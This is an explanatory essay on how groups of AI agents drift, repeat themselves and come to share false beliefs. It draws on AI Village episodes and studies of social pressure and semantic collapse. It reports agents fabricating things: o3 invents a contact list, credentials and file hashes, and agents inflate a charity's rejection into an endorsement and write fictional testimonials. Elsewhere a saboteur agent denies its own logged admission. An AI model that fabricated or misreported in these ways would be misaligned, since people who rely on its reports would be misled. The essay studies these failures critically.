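The pair that kept its solution consisted of two copies of DeepSeek-R1 70B, which stayed on the task largely by repeating themselves for 7,655 exchanges. The researchers suggest that agents are likely to keep a correct solution for only a limited time. Three pairs working on one task are too few to establish how long that is, but their results are a good reason to save the program and end the conversation as soon as the program passes its tests.

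Agents can also stray from their own role by copying a partner. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) found this in up to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and setting. It tended to appear once agents had taken seven or more turns.

### When o3's habits disappeared

The Village's organisers removed o3 at the end of November 2025, but GPT-5.1, which had joined two weeks earlier, showed similar habits. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, it spent weeks guarding the records for a set of data that never arrived. GPT-5.1 was also the model that resisted drift best in the investment simulation, so choosing between two kinds of stock is apparently a poor test of whether an agent will notice that its work has become pointless.

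GPT-5.2, which arrived on 12 December 2025, seems to mark the change among OpenAI's models. In February 2026, when the agent had been in the Village for less than two months, Tekofsky wrote that it had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals for spreadsheets and inventing resources. AI Digest's later profile, *GPT-5.2*, calls it the "resident auditor" and describes it checking exhibits in the agents' online museum. It still kept records and fingerprints, but used them on work that other agents were doing for the goal.

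Tekofsky found that agents generally stayed on task for longer at the end of 2025 than early in the year, when they often became distracted within minutes or hours. The later agents still tended to become less effective once they had finished the most obvious jobs.

The Doctors Without Borders fundraiser in spring 2026 suggests that the improvement lasted. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a trivia game about the charity and a live question session for donors, all connected to the goal. But the campaign raised $510, compared with about $2,000 for the Village's first fundraiser in 2025. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the difference mainly to a smaller human audience. In 2025 people could join the chat and sometimes distracted the agents, but the audience was also the main source of donations.

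## Shared false beliefs and the senseless actions that follow

An agent can stay on its goal and still behave absurdly if it believes something untrue. In June 2025 the four agents in the AI Village were trying to bring 100 people to an event, and they spent days searching for a file of 93 contacts that didn't exist. If it had existed, the search would have made sense, since inviting 93 people would have helped them reach their goal. Likewise, the agents in Emergence World's mixed town acted sensibly in writing a welcome letter if they thought a new member was about to arrive.

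The agents' behaviour is easy to explain given their false belief. It is harder to explain how several of them came to hold it, and why they kept it when people told them it was wrong.

### The 93-person contact list

The agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 was in charge of finding a venue and had already made up a budget and a phone for the job. On 10 June the organisers told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then made a sign-up form and began promoting the event on Twitter.

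According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 then made up a 93-person mailing list for no apparent reason. It told Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Given that name, an agent that opened the file could conclude that the export had failed, rather than that the list didn't exist.

All four agents then tried to recover the contacts. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software computes a hash from a file's contents, so a real one would be good evidence that o3 had the file. But an SHA-256 hash looks like 64 random characters, and nobody without the file can tell a real one from an invented one.

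Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it. Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" it from its own mailbox, producing a mailing list of the agents themselves and the help desk. Sonnet's version added three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets.

By 13 June the agents believed they had lost some sign-ups, which is apparently how they now thought of the contacts. Binksmith wrote to them that day that he thought "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". After four days, the agents accepted that the list had never existed.

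Four days at two hours a day is eight hours, and Tekofsky estimates that the search took more than eight hours of each agent's time. That is over 32 hours across the group, about a sixth of the time they had for the whole goal. The search may also have kept them from looking in the right place. Two days before the event, they thought nobody had confirmed, until Opus opened the real sign-up form and found eight people on it.

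Nobody knows where o3 got the number 93, but Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes a habit that could have produced it. When o3 can't find the data it needs, it makes up a plausible placeholder and later treats it as real. For example, when o3 was starting with a fresh memory and got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it proposed an invented name and password. When asked for a personal website, it invented a human called Alex Doe to put on it. Tekofsky found that o3 did this much more than the Village's other models, though she gives no counts.

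The other three agents had no such habit, but they passed the claim on. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", which fits the fact that the group agreed to 96 percent of o3's requests. But agreement alone doesn't explain why this claim persisted. During the same goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a good illustration for the story and emailed it to everyone, and the others ignored it. AI Digest was still trying to work out why some information enters the agents' shared memory and some doesn't. One difference is that o3's claim gave the others a task. An agent that starts looking for a list has to write down what it is looking for, and then finds that note in its memory the next day.

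### Counting one source five times

The agents' mistake can be put in terms of probability. Evidence favours a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that an agent is three times as likely to report a contact list if there is one. Its report is then 3-to-1 evidence for the list. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio:

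$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}.$$

If five agents each look for themselves and report a list, the combined evidence that the list exists is $3^5 = 243$ to 1. But if four of them only repeat the first, they would have said the same thing whether or not the list existed. Each repetition has a ratio of 1, so the combined evidence is still $3 \times 1^4 = 3$ to 1.

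Counting copies of a report as new evidence can turn an unlikely claim into a near certainty. If the odds of a list are 1 to 20 at the start, one real report raises its probability to about 13 percent. An agent that also counts the four copies of that report as new evidence arrives at 92 percent.

Failed searches should also have counted. Suppose a search would find a real list four times out of five. Coming back with nothing is then five times as likely if there is no list, so a single honest search more than cancels o3's report. The agents made many searches and treated the result as a technical problem. (Searching the same folder again adds little, for the same reason that copies do.)

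Agents don't do this arithmetic, and nobody measured how confident the Village's agents were. But an agent reading the chat sees several colleagues mention a list and has few clues about who got it from whom. As Kozobarich puts it, "consensus has gravity". She describes an experiment in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, but for a bad reason. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which might have been fake, and they treated their agreement as a second check.

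### How summaries lose their doubts

An agent can also give itself a false belief when it summarizes its memory, because the summary keeps what it concluded and tends to drop how sure it was. Suppose it first writes, "o3 says there is a list of 93 contacts, but I haven't seen it." After it shortens its memory, this becomes "List of 93 contacts from o3, not yet found," and after another round, "Find the list of 93 contacts." Every version contains what the agent needs to act, but the last one leaves out any doubt that the list exists.

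I made up these notes, but a real agent might well cut the doubt too, because it takes up space and doesn't tell the agent what to do next. If each rewrite has an 80 percent chance of keeping the doubt, it has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five rewrites ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

Kozobarich gives examples of notes, such as "I verified before reporting", that sound settled even if the checking was incomplete. An agent that reads such a note in the next session can't tell how careful the check was.

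This also makes corrections harder. When four agents have each saved a claim, a human's message has to change all four memories, and the correction has to remain in each memory after it is next shortened.

### Which corrections work

Some corrections work at once. AI Digest reports that the agents quickly gave up on o3's imaginary credit card when Binksmith told them it was a hallucination. No agent had yet done any work that depended on the card, so the idea was easy to abandon.

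The correction didn't change the assumption behind the card, which was that the group had money. Within days o3 had invented a budget, and Sonnet negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500.

A later false belief spread much further but still ended quickly. By February 2026 the agents generally believed that only administrators could switch on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes files as a website. They had written this into their handbook, along with a glossary entry on the "bottleneck" and a crisis procedure for it. Binksmith then explained that a project's creator could do it. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.6 immediately switched the service on for the handbook, then corrected 18 handbook files.

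In this case one successful attempt settled the matter. Showing that a document doesn't exist is much harder, because a search would also fail if someone had moved or deleted it.

Kozobarich describes agents that hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them the document didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search and their discussion of whether the document was real, but this was not evidence that it existed. Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

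Kozobarich doesn't date this incident or name the agents who searched. She also says that agents usually accept human corrections readily. These agents had some reason to be cautious because viewers had tricked them in the early months, but it would be strange for the organisers to trick them with a false denial.

The agents also gave records more weight than a human's word in a game where they had to catch saboteurs. They voted out an agent named Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an administrator confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

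### A rejection becomes an endorsement

In autumn 2025 the Village's agents were trying to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a website that checks which benefits a person qualifies for, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Tekofsky reports that only one charity, Heifer International, replied. It turned the tool down twice, in separate emails to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

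Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have reviewed the tool because it had "politely declined but engaged". Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails.

| Agent | What it told people about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Found the tool valuable, and tested how fast it loaded (o3 had done this test) |
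| Haiku 4.5 | Had fully adopted the tool |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Opus 4.1 | Had "validated" it and was "deploying globally" |

According to Kozobarich, the agents had saved the supposed validation in memory as something to include in all future outreach. One email claimed that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

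Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection. The rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof were both in its notes and in every prompt. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. An agent that reads two contradictory notes can apparently use whichever one suits the email it is writing.

The emails for the Village's next project, a daily puzzle game, suggest another cause. There was no misread reply this time, and most of the agents began accurately, but after five or ten emails they were making things up. Opus claimed that "many teachers" were using the game, and Sonnet 3.7 wrote fictional testimonials. The idea that Heifer had validated the tool probably did spread as a false belief, but much of the embellishment looks more like advertising.

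Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to deceive anyone in these emails. A later review of 109,000 reasoning summaries did find 64 cases across the Village in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did so. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, but they were truthful, so the pressure to promote a project doesn't affect every model equally.

### Dropping a true belief

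A group can also talk an agent out of a true belief. On 27 November 2025, Opus 4.5 replied to a question about gullibility that Zack M. Davis had left as a comment on its blog, and told the other agents. Twelve minutes later, Sonnet 4.5 announced that Davis had asked the question on its own blog. The Claude agents often mix one another up because the chat is full of similar names.

Sonnet searched its own four posts, found no such comment, and declared this the day's fourth "false completion", a task that an agent wrongly believes it has finished. Opus 4.5 began to doubt itself. It went to its own post and clicked a comment icon marked "1", which opened a blank reply form. It concluded that it had imagined its reply and wrote another. It then looked at the post's main page and found both replies there.

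Even so, Opus published an essay repeating the false claim that it had hallucinated. A reader pointed out the mistake, and Opus corrected itself in the chat at about noon. Opus had given up a true belief because a colleague had searched the wrong blog.

The same model did this again in the saboteur game. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed, but Sonnet denied having said so. Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, and Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message. Sonnet's confident denial outweighed the logs, which were the best evidence anyone had, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

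In both incidents, the agents had learned to watch for hallucinations but doubted the wrong thing, so telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped. They needed to check the primary record (the right blog or the chat log) and accept what it showed.

The agents sometimes explained their disagreements in a way that made everyone right. AI Digest reports that by the end of the blogging weeks, they had concluded that they were working in "divergent realities" in which the same files and pages looked different to different agents. In the case of Davis's comment, two agents had simply been looking at different blogs.

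### A shared story in August 2026

Newer models still sometimes have this problem. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, uses timestamps from the Village's recordings to reconstruct a dispute about a loan. Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the play money of the prediction site Manifold Markets. On 6 August 2026 someone really broke into its account and sent most of its mana away. Other users then urged it to repay the loan with what was left.

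Opus 4.5 passed one of these requests on to another user but didn't tell that user that Opus 4.6 had refused. Meanwhile, GLM-5.2, the agent responsible for the others' well-being, told the group that Opus 4.6 was facing a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

The next morning Opus 4.5 found its own message asking for the money to go to the lender. It didn't remember sending the message, which contradicted the story the agents now shared, so it suspected that someone had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another instance of the pattern it had been tracking. The agents drafted a public post about the impersonation.

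The recordings show clearly that Opus 4.5 wrote the message. They are weaker evidence for floomf2653's other conclusion, that GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to refuse to repay the loan at all. The refusal came after the warnings, but also after a real hack, which alone could have made Opus 4.6 defensive. Some of the pressure was also real, but the agents mistakenly treated honest requests for repayment as attacks.

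### The "Mandela effect" experiment

Many people remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013. Shared false memories like this one are called the Mandela effect. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can pick up such a memory from other agents.

They collected 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 tasks and put them to 13 models. Each model first answered alone. For each question, a language model picked the most plausible wrong answer, and a group of agents then argued for it before the tested model answered again. In one version, the agents had no assigned roles. In another, each had a role: one introduced the wrong answer, one added invented details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before accepting it.

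Xu and colleagues also tested what happens after a delay. The software condensed the conversation into a short summary of beliefs, and the model answered in a new conversation with only the summary to go on. Their main measure is the reality shift rate,

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{questions right alone but wrong after the discussion}}{\text{questions right alone}}.$$

| Model | No roles, at once | No roles, from a summary | Roles, at once |
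|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 34.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

Every model gave up many correct answers, even on general knowledge questions. Answering alone, the models got only 9.4 percent of those questions wrong, but after a discussion without roles they gave up 48 percent of their correct answers. Larger models weren't reliably better at keeping correct answers. The smallest Qwen3 model gave up 89.3 percent of its correct answers in at least one of the four group conditions, and the largest gave up 92.2 percent.

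The table leaves out the fourth condition, with roles and a summary, because the published figures for it contradict each other. Working alone, GPT-5 got 17.6 percent of questions wrong. If it lost only 1.7 percent of its right answers in this condition, as the paper reports, its error rate can't be above about 19 percent, but the paper gives it as 39.3 percent. The figures for ten of the 13 models have the same problem in this condition, and none do in the others.

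In groups without roles, 12 of the 13 models were less likely to give the false answer when they worked from a summary, which seems to go against the idea that summaries harden false beliefs. Xu and colleagues compare this to a fading memory. But the models had learned the answers to these questions in training, so once the persuasive conversation was gone, a model could fall back on what it knew. Agents in the Village had not learned in training whether o3 had a contact list, and their notes and colleagues were often all they had to go on unless they checked.

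The number of agents mattered less than a simple count would suggest. In groups without roles, the shift rate for two of the models rose from about 37 percent with one agent to 56 percent with seven, then levelled off. The first agent therefore accounted for most of the shift, and the others added far less than independent evidence would. In groups with roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then fell. In groups of nine or more, models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think that so much coordinated agreement made the models suspicious.

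Instructions can also make a model suspicious. When a prompt told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and demand reasons for changing it, its shift rate with roles fell from 56 to 17 percent. Training was riskier because it could make a model distrust its colleagues whatever they said, like the agents that treated a correct denial as gaslighting. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to resist false claims became much harder to mislead, but it abandoned the right answer 38.5 percent of the time when the group supported that answer. Adding examples of helpful colleagues to the training reduced that rate to 1.1 percent and kept most of the resistance to false claims.

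The experiment shows that a model will give a false answer under social pressure, which isn't quite the same as a group coming to share a false belief. Only one agent could be misled, since the others were following instructions to mislead it, and it had no way to look anything up. In the Village, nobody planted the contact list, and the agents could check the internet and their own files.

### "Shared hallucination" in the Gemini town

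Akkil and colleagues classify the Gemini town in Emergence World as "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". The label applies to a town if its population is intact, violations keep accumulating, and its agents talk a great deal and keep up elaborate shared stories with no basis in the recorded state of the world. The Gemini agents held long philosophical conversations.

Only the last of these conditions involves false belief, and the paper gives the least evidence for it. The figures for survivors, posts and crimes all come from the logs. For the stories, the paper gives no list of claims, no count of how many agents accepted them and no example history from this town. The researchers chose the label themselves as the best fit from five options in a scheme they call "intentionally coarse". They plan to have a language model apply the scheme and to measure how often it agrees with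 them, but have not published the result.

The researchers' search for lies comes closest to testing whether the agents shared false beliefs. In the Gemini town, it flagged 16 statements as deception. The researchers confirmed five against the records, rejected three, and could not verify the other eight because there was no record to compare them with. As an example of this kind of claim, they give "I rewrote the ledger", from a world in which no tool can alter the ledger. Eight such claims in 15 days would show that some agents were bluffing, but not that the town shared a false belief.

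The agents may not have believed their stories either. Every agent's prompt promised "many secrets to uncover", called for a scientific revolution, and encouraged it to "evolve", so an agent that talks grandly about transformation could be playing the part it was given. One way to tell is whether it acts on what it says, as the Village's agents did when they spent four days searching for a list.

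By that standard, the mixed town's preparations for Lux, the member who never arrived, are a better-documented case. The Gemini town's label is a reason to read its logs closely, but until someone does, the label is weak evidence that a whole population can lose touch with its world.

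## Drift into repetition and nonsense

Agents can also drift into nonsense without believing anything false. During the AI Village's holiday in May 2025, o3 proposed that the four agents take turns adding sentences to a short story. It began with "four digital friends" who discover "a shimmering portal". According to AI Digest's summary, the story lasted the rest of that day and part of the next, and ran to more than 160 sentences. By sentence 86, the agents were describing reality as "a playground of simultaneous yes-and possibilities". They wrote about mnemonic pollen, pluriversal personhood and beings who learn to "cultivate fertile voids". When Binksmith checked on them, they had reached sentence 154, in which "Architects of Becoming" navigate "Cosmic Resonance Lattices".

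The summary, which a model wrote, praises this as coherent fiction. The quoted sentences are grammatical, but not much happens in them.

### Four kinds of drift

"Drift" can mean at least four different changes in a long conversation:

- **Verbatim repetition:** agents send the same words, or nearly the same words, over and over.
- **Narrowing of meaning:** agents keep finding new words for a shrinking range of ideas.
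- **Change of topic:** the conversation moves to another subject, which may be harmless.
- **Loss of sense:** messages break down into fragments that mean nothing.

Repetition, nonsense and narrowing can each happen without the others. Two agents can say goodbye forty times and make sense every time, and a meaningless string of random characters may never repeat. Judging by the quoted lines, the Village's story mostly narrowed. The agents kept inventing terms, but a fractal corridor, a resonance lattice and a cosmos with one heartbeat all express the idea that everything is connected. Nobody has measured this, and a reader of the whole story might find more variety.

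### Getting stuck on a phrase

Verbatim repetition is the easiest kind to detect. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) studied it by having two older models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, answer each other. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers supplied one opening sentence, from a source such as a novel or news article, and no other instructions. Each model read only the other's last message, and messages were limited to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

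In 35 of 50 conversations, the models fell into a loop within 25 turns, counting one message from each model as a turn. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended as a list of places the speaker likes to go, including the local grocery store, the local pharmacy and the local post office. Some of the other 15 conversations suddenly changed subject or broke into computer code.

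Maiti and colleagues also wrote a rule for finding loops automatically. If $d_t$ is the distance between message $t$ and the message before it, the rule marks a conversation as looping when

$$d_t < c, \qquad d_{t+1} < c \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{t+2} < c$$

for some cutoff $c$. The researchers set the cutoff by comparing the rule's results with conversations they had labelled by hand. Of the four kinds of distance they tried, one based on embeddings gave the clearest signal.

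The rule would miss some loops. If one agent keeps asking for news and the other keeps answering that the upload has failed, each message differs from the one before it even though the exchange repeats. Comparing each message with the one two steps back would catch this case.

This setup made loops likely because a base model that sees only a 50-token fragment can do little except continue the fragment's pattern. Newer chat models with more text in context can keep producing new words for a very long time, so detecting their drift requires a measure of meaning.

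### Measuring the range of meanings

Cosine distance treats two embeddings as vectors and depends on how far apart their directions are:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, divided long conversations into blocks of ten rounds and computed a vector for each block. They then used three distances:

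- **Within-run diversity** is the distance between the current block and the first block of the same run.
- **Divergence degree** is the distance between a block and the one just before it.
- **Cross-run diversity** is the average distance between blocks from the same point in separate runs.

They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of $n$ texts contains. To calculate it, one makes a table of the cosine similarity (one minus the distance) of every pair of texts and divides each entry by $n$. The eigenvalues of this table, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, add up to 1 and describe how the variety is spread over independent directions. The score is

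$$V = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

A set of identical texts scores 1, and a set of $n$ entirely unrelated texts scores $n$. Dividing by $n$ gives a normalised score of at most 1.

For example, if $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, the distance is 0.2 from $a$ to $b$, 0.4 from $a$ to $c$, and 0.04 from $b$ to $c$.

If these are the first three blocks of one run, within-run diversity rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the divergence degree falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The conversation is still moving away from its start, but it now changes very little from one block to the next. If they are instead the same block from three separate runs, cross-run diversity is the average of the three distances, about 0.21. The eigenvalues are about 0.86, 0.14 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of 1.5, meaning that the three texts contain about one and a half distinct meanings. The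 normalised score is 0.5.

Any one of these measures can be misleading on its own. If a conversation jumps to a new subject and then repeats a single sentence forever, its within-run diversity stays high, but the Vendi score of its messages drops to the minimum.

### A thousand rounds with nothing to do

In Kong and colleagues' main experiment, three copies of a model talked to one another with no topic, task or reward. The researchers told them in the prompt that they existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules" and could take any action. The copies spoke in a random order each round, and could read the recent conversation and older messages that the software retrieved. The researchers ran this experiment for 1,000 rounds, three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Counting shorter experiments, they tested ten models under 73 conditions.

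The agents kept using new words, but their range of meanings did not grow. In the second half of the runs, the text's average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19 and was no longer clearly rising. The normalised Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. When the researchers sorted the agents' words into topics without using embeddings, the effective number of topics in a block also fell, from 2.4 to 1.6.

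"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. Within-run diversity rose early on and then levelled off, and the Vendi score fell by only about 3 percent. The loss of about a third of the topics is better evidence that the conversations narrowed.

The growing vocabulary is also less remarkable than it sounds, because random word choice would produce nearly as much growth. A program that draws words at random, in proportion to how often each appeared in the run, would have used about 3,380 different words by round 500, compared with about 3,570 for the agents.

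To see whether people narrow in the same way, Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. For each question, they collected 20,000 tokens of human comments and had groups of three agents generate a discussion of the same length. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for agents. The normalised Vendi scores were further apart, at 0.562 for people and 0.249 for agents. As the discussions went on, the human score rose slightly and the agents' score fell slightly.

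A larger comparison used 2,000 Reddit threads. On average, comments were 0.33 further from the first comment than agents' messages were from their own first message. Agents write longer messages than people do, and adjusting for length reduced the gap to between 0.21 and 0.25.

Reddit is a hard standard for the agents to meet, though. New people with different experiences keep joining a thread, and many answer the original question without reading the other replies. The agents in each group were three copies of one model. Adjusting for the number of contributors left most of the gap in place, but it doesn't remove the other differences between a public forum and a closed conversation. It would be fairer to compare the agents with three people shut in a room for 1,000 rounds with nothing to discuss, who might start repeating themselves too.

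### Thirteen attempts to stop it

Kong and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time, usually for three runs of 200 rounds per model.

| Change | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature from 0 to 2 | 4 | No reliable gain, and a sharp fall at 2 for two models |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | 4 | No gain within runs, and runs became more alike for three models |
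| No long-term memory | 1 | Runs became more alike |
| More varied selection of old messages | 4 | No gain within runs, and runs became more alike for two models |
| Other prompts, including personas | 4 | No reliable gain, and several made runs more alike |
| Three different models together | 3 | No gain within runs, and runs became slightly more alike |
| "Uncensored" models | 2 | No reliable gain |
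| Suppressing agreeableness inside the model | 1 | No detectable change |
| Penalising words that resemble recent messages | 1 | Runs became more alike |
| Training the model for diversity | 1 | Runs moved apart, but the text was nonsense |
| Groups of 1, 5 or 10 | 4 | No reliable gain |
| Two other multi-agent frameworks | 5 | No reliable gain |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | 1 | Temporary changes only |

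Even a single agent writing to itself levelled off in much the same way, so the group may not be the cause.

With so few runs, a useful change could easily have gone undetected. Under AutoGen, one of the two other frameworks, Phi-4's within-run diversity was 0.20 higher than usual. That difference is about as large as the average main run's shift from its starting point over 1,000 rounds, but it could still be due to chance.

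Some of the falls in diversity are also hard to interpret. One set of prompts asked the agents to brainstorm as AI researchers and never converge, and made one agent responsible for keeping minority ideas in the discussion. These prompts reduced diversity within runs for two models and made separate runs more alike for three. But they also gave the agents a subject, which the standard prompt did not, so the agents had a good reason to stay in one area.

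### Why more randomness meant less variety

A model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how randomly the model picks each token. When $T$ is close to 0, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, and raising $T$ makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose that at $T = 1$ the best token has a 90 percent chance, and the other 10 percent is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. Doubling the temperature replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best token's chance falls below 1 percent, because each of the others becomes a little more likely and there are so many of them. In real models a few good alternatives hold most of the remaining probability, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

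When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold and GPT-4-mini's grew 21-fold. Within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 for GPT-4-mini. Cross-run diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini.

At the highest temperature, the text was full of stray names, scraps of code and words from several languages, which explains the huge vocabulary. But any ten rounds of random fragments look much like any other ten. Kong and colleagues suggest that once the text stops making sense, later messages have no ideas to develop. The embedding model may also place most gibberish close together, whatever words it contains.

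DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no such clear fall, and the researchers don't claim that high temperatures generally reduce diversity.

### Training for diversity

Qwen-7B was the only model they trained to be more diverse. At each step, it produced six possible replies, and the software scored each one roughly as

$$r = 0.7\,\ln(1 - s_{\text{recent}}) + 0.3\,\ln(1 - s_{\text{start}}),$$

where $s_{\text{recent}}$ is the reply's similarity to recent messages, including those of the other agents, and $s_{\text{start}}$ its similarity to the first three rounds. Training made replies with above-average scores more likely.

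A reply didn't need to make sense to score well, and the training favoured gibberish because it is very different from a sensible conversation. The researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but it was too weak to keep the text readable. One run ended up repeating "next step" in English and Chinese among bits of code, while another kept returning to the word "mathematical".

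Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the training had at least partly worked. Cross-run diversity rose by 0.26 because each run settled on different nonsense. Within-run diversity seemed to rise even more, by 0.40, but most of that came from one early jump. When the researchers measured from the second block instead of the first, the increase was only 0.09 and could have been chance.

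### A possible mechanism

Kong and colleagues propose that the narrowing comes from a feedback loop much like the one behind CAMEL's endless goodbyes. As agents continue from their own earlier text, common ideas become more common and rare ones disappear. Something similar happens when developers train new models on the output of old ones, but here the models don't change.

Three pieces of evidence of varying strength support this idea. In the 200-round runs, 92 percent of the words that were most common early on were still in use at the end, compared with 17 percent of the rarest. This is weak support, because in any text a word used once may never be needed again.

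A compression test is more informative. A compression program saves space by storing repeated passages only once. Late passages were easier to compress when the program also had the run's earlier text. This text helped more than earlier text from another run by the same model, and the difference grew with time. The agents were apparently increasingly reusing their own history, as well as their model's usual phrases.

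The third piece of evidence comes from inside a model. A language model's attention heads draw on earlier text, and some of them, called induction heads, help it continue patterns. If "fertile" was followed by "voids" earlier, an induction head makes "voids" more likely when "fertile" appears again. Kong and colleagues ran the agents' transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 places where this could happen. In 61 percent of them, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had been dominant so far. On average, that continuation scored 3.9 higher than matched alternatives, which makes it about 50 times as likely.

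This shows that induction heads perform their usual function in these conversations. To explain the narrowing, they should also get stronger as a conversation goes on. The evidence for that is modest, since the trend was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.038$) and comes from one small model. A better test would be to switch these heads off and see whether the conversation broadens. The researchers describe the feedback loop as a candidate mechanism.

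They found less support for a more familiar explanation, agreeableness. They adjusted Llama 3 8B's internal activity, which reduced its tendency to side with the user by 58 percent. The adjusted model was so reluctant to agree that it began its answer with "No" when asked to confirm that 2 + 2 = 4. Conversations among these agents narrowed just as much, so in this model at least, a conversation could narrow without agreeableness. Agreeableness may still explain why the Village's agents never cut anything from the Global Data Mosaic.

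### Each model settles in its own place

Different models' conversations remained distinguishable as they drifted. Kong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise five models from short conversations. In new 1,000-round runs, it identified the right model from a single round 97 percent of the time and was no less accurate near the end of the runs.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines these differences in debates, where one agent supported a position and another opposed it for 20 turns. The debates covered 20 controversial topics and used seven models. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play. The researchers embedded every reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remaining differences reflected how a model argued more than what it argued about.

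Debates between copies of the same model started close together, then moved to different regions depending on the model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. The pattern was much the same when the agents had no assigned sides and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

One of their tests is weaker than it looks. It takes the average squared distance between model A's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour, B, and divides it by the spread of A's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model passes, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But no model could fail. If $W$ is the spread of a model's endpoints and $\mu$ their centre, the score is equal to

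$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W_A},$$

which is above 1 even when both models have the same centre. Two identical clouds of points would score 2. The repeated debates and the classifier are better evidence that models settle in different places.

In mixed play, the two models' final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than their final replies in self-play. Some convergence is expected because agents in the same debate respond to the same messages. However, GPT-4.1 nano moved further toward its partner than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint in self-play and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. The models also moved in other directions, by about 0.8 on the same scale, so a mixed pair often ended somewhere that neither model would have reached with a copy of itself.

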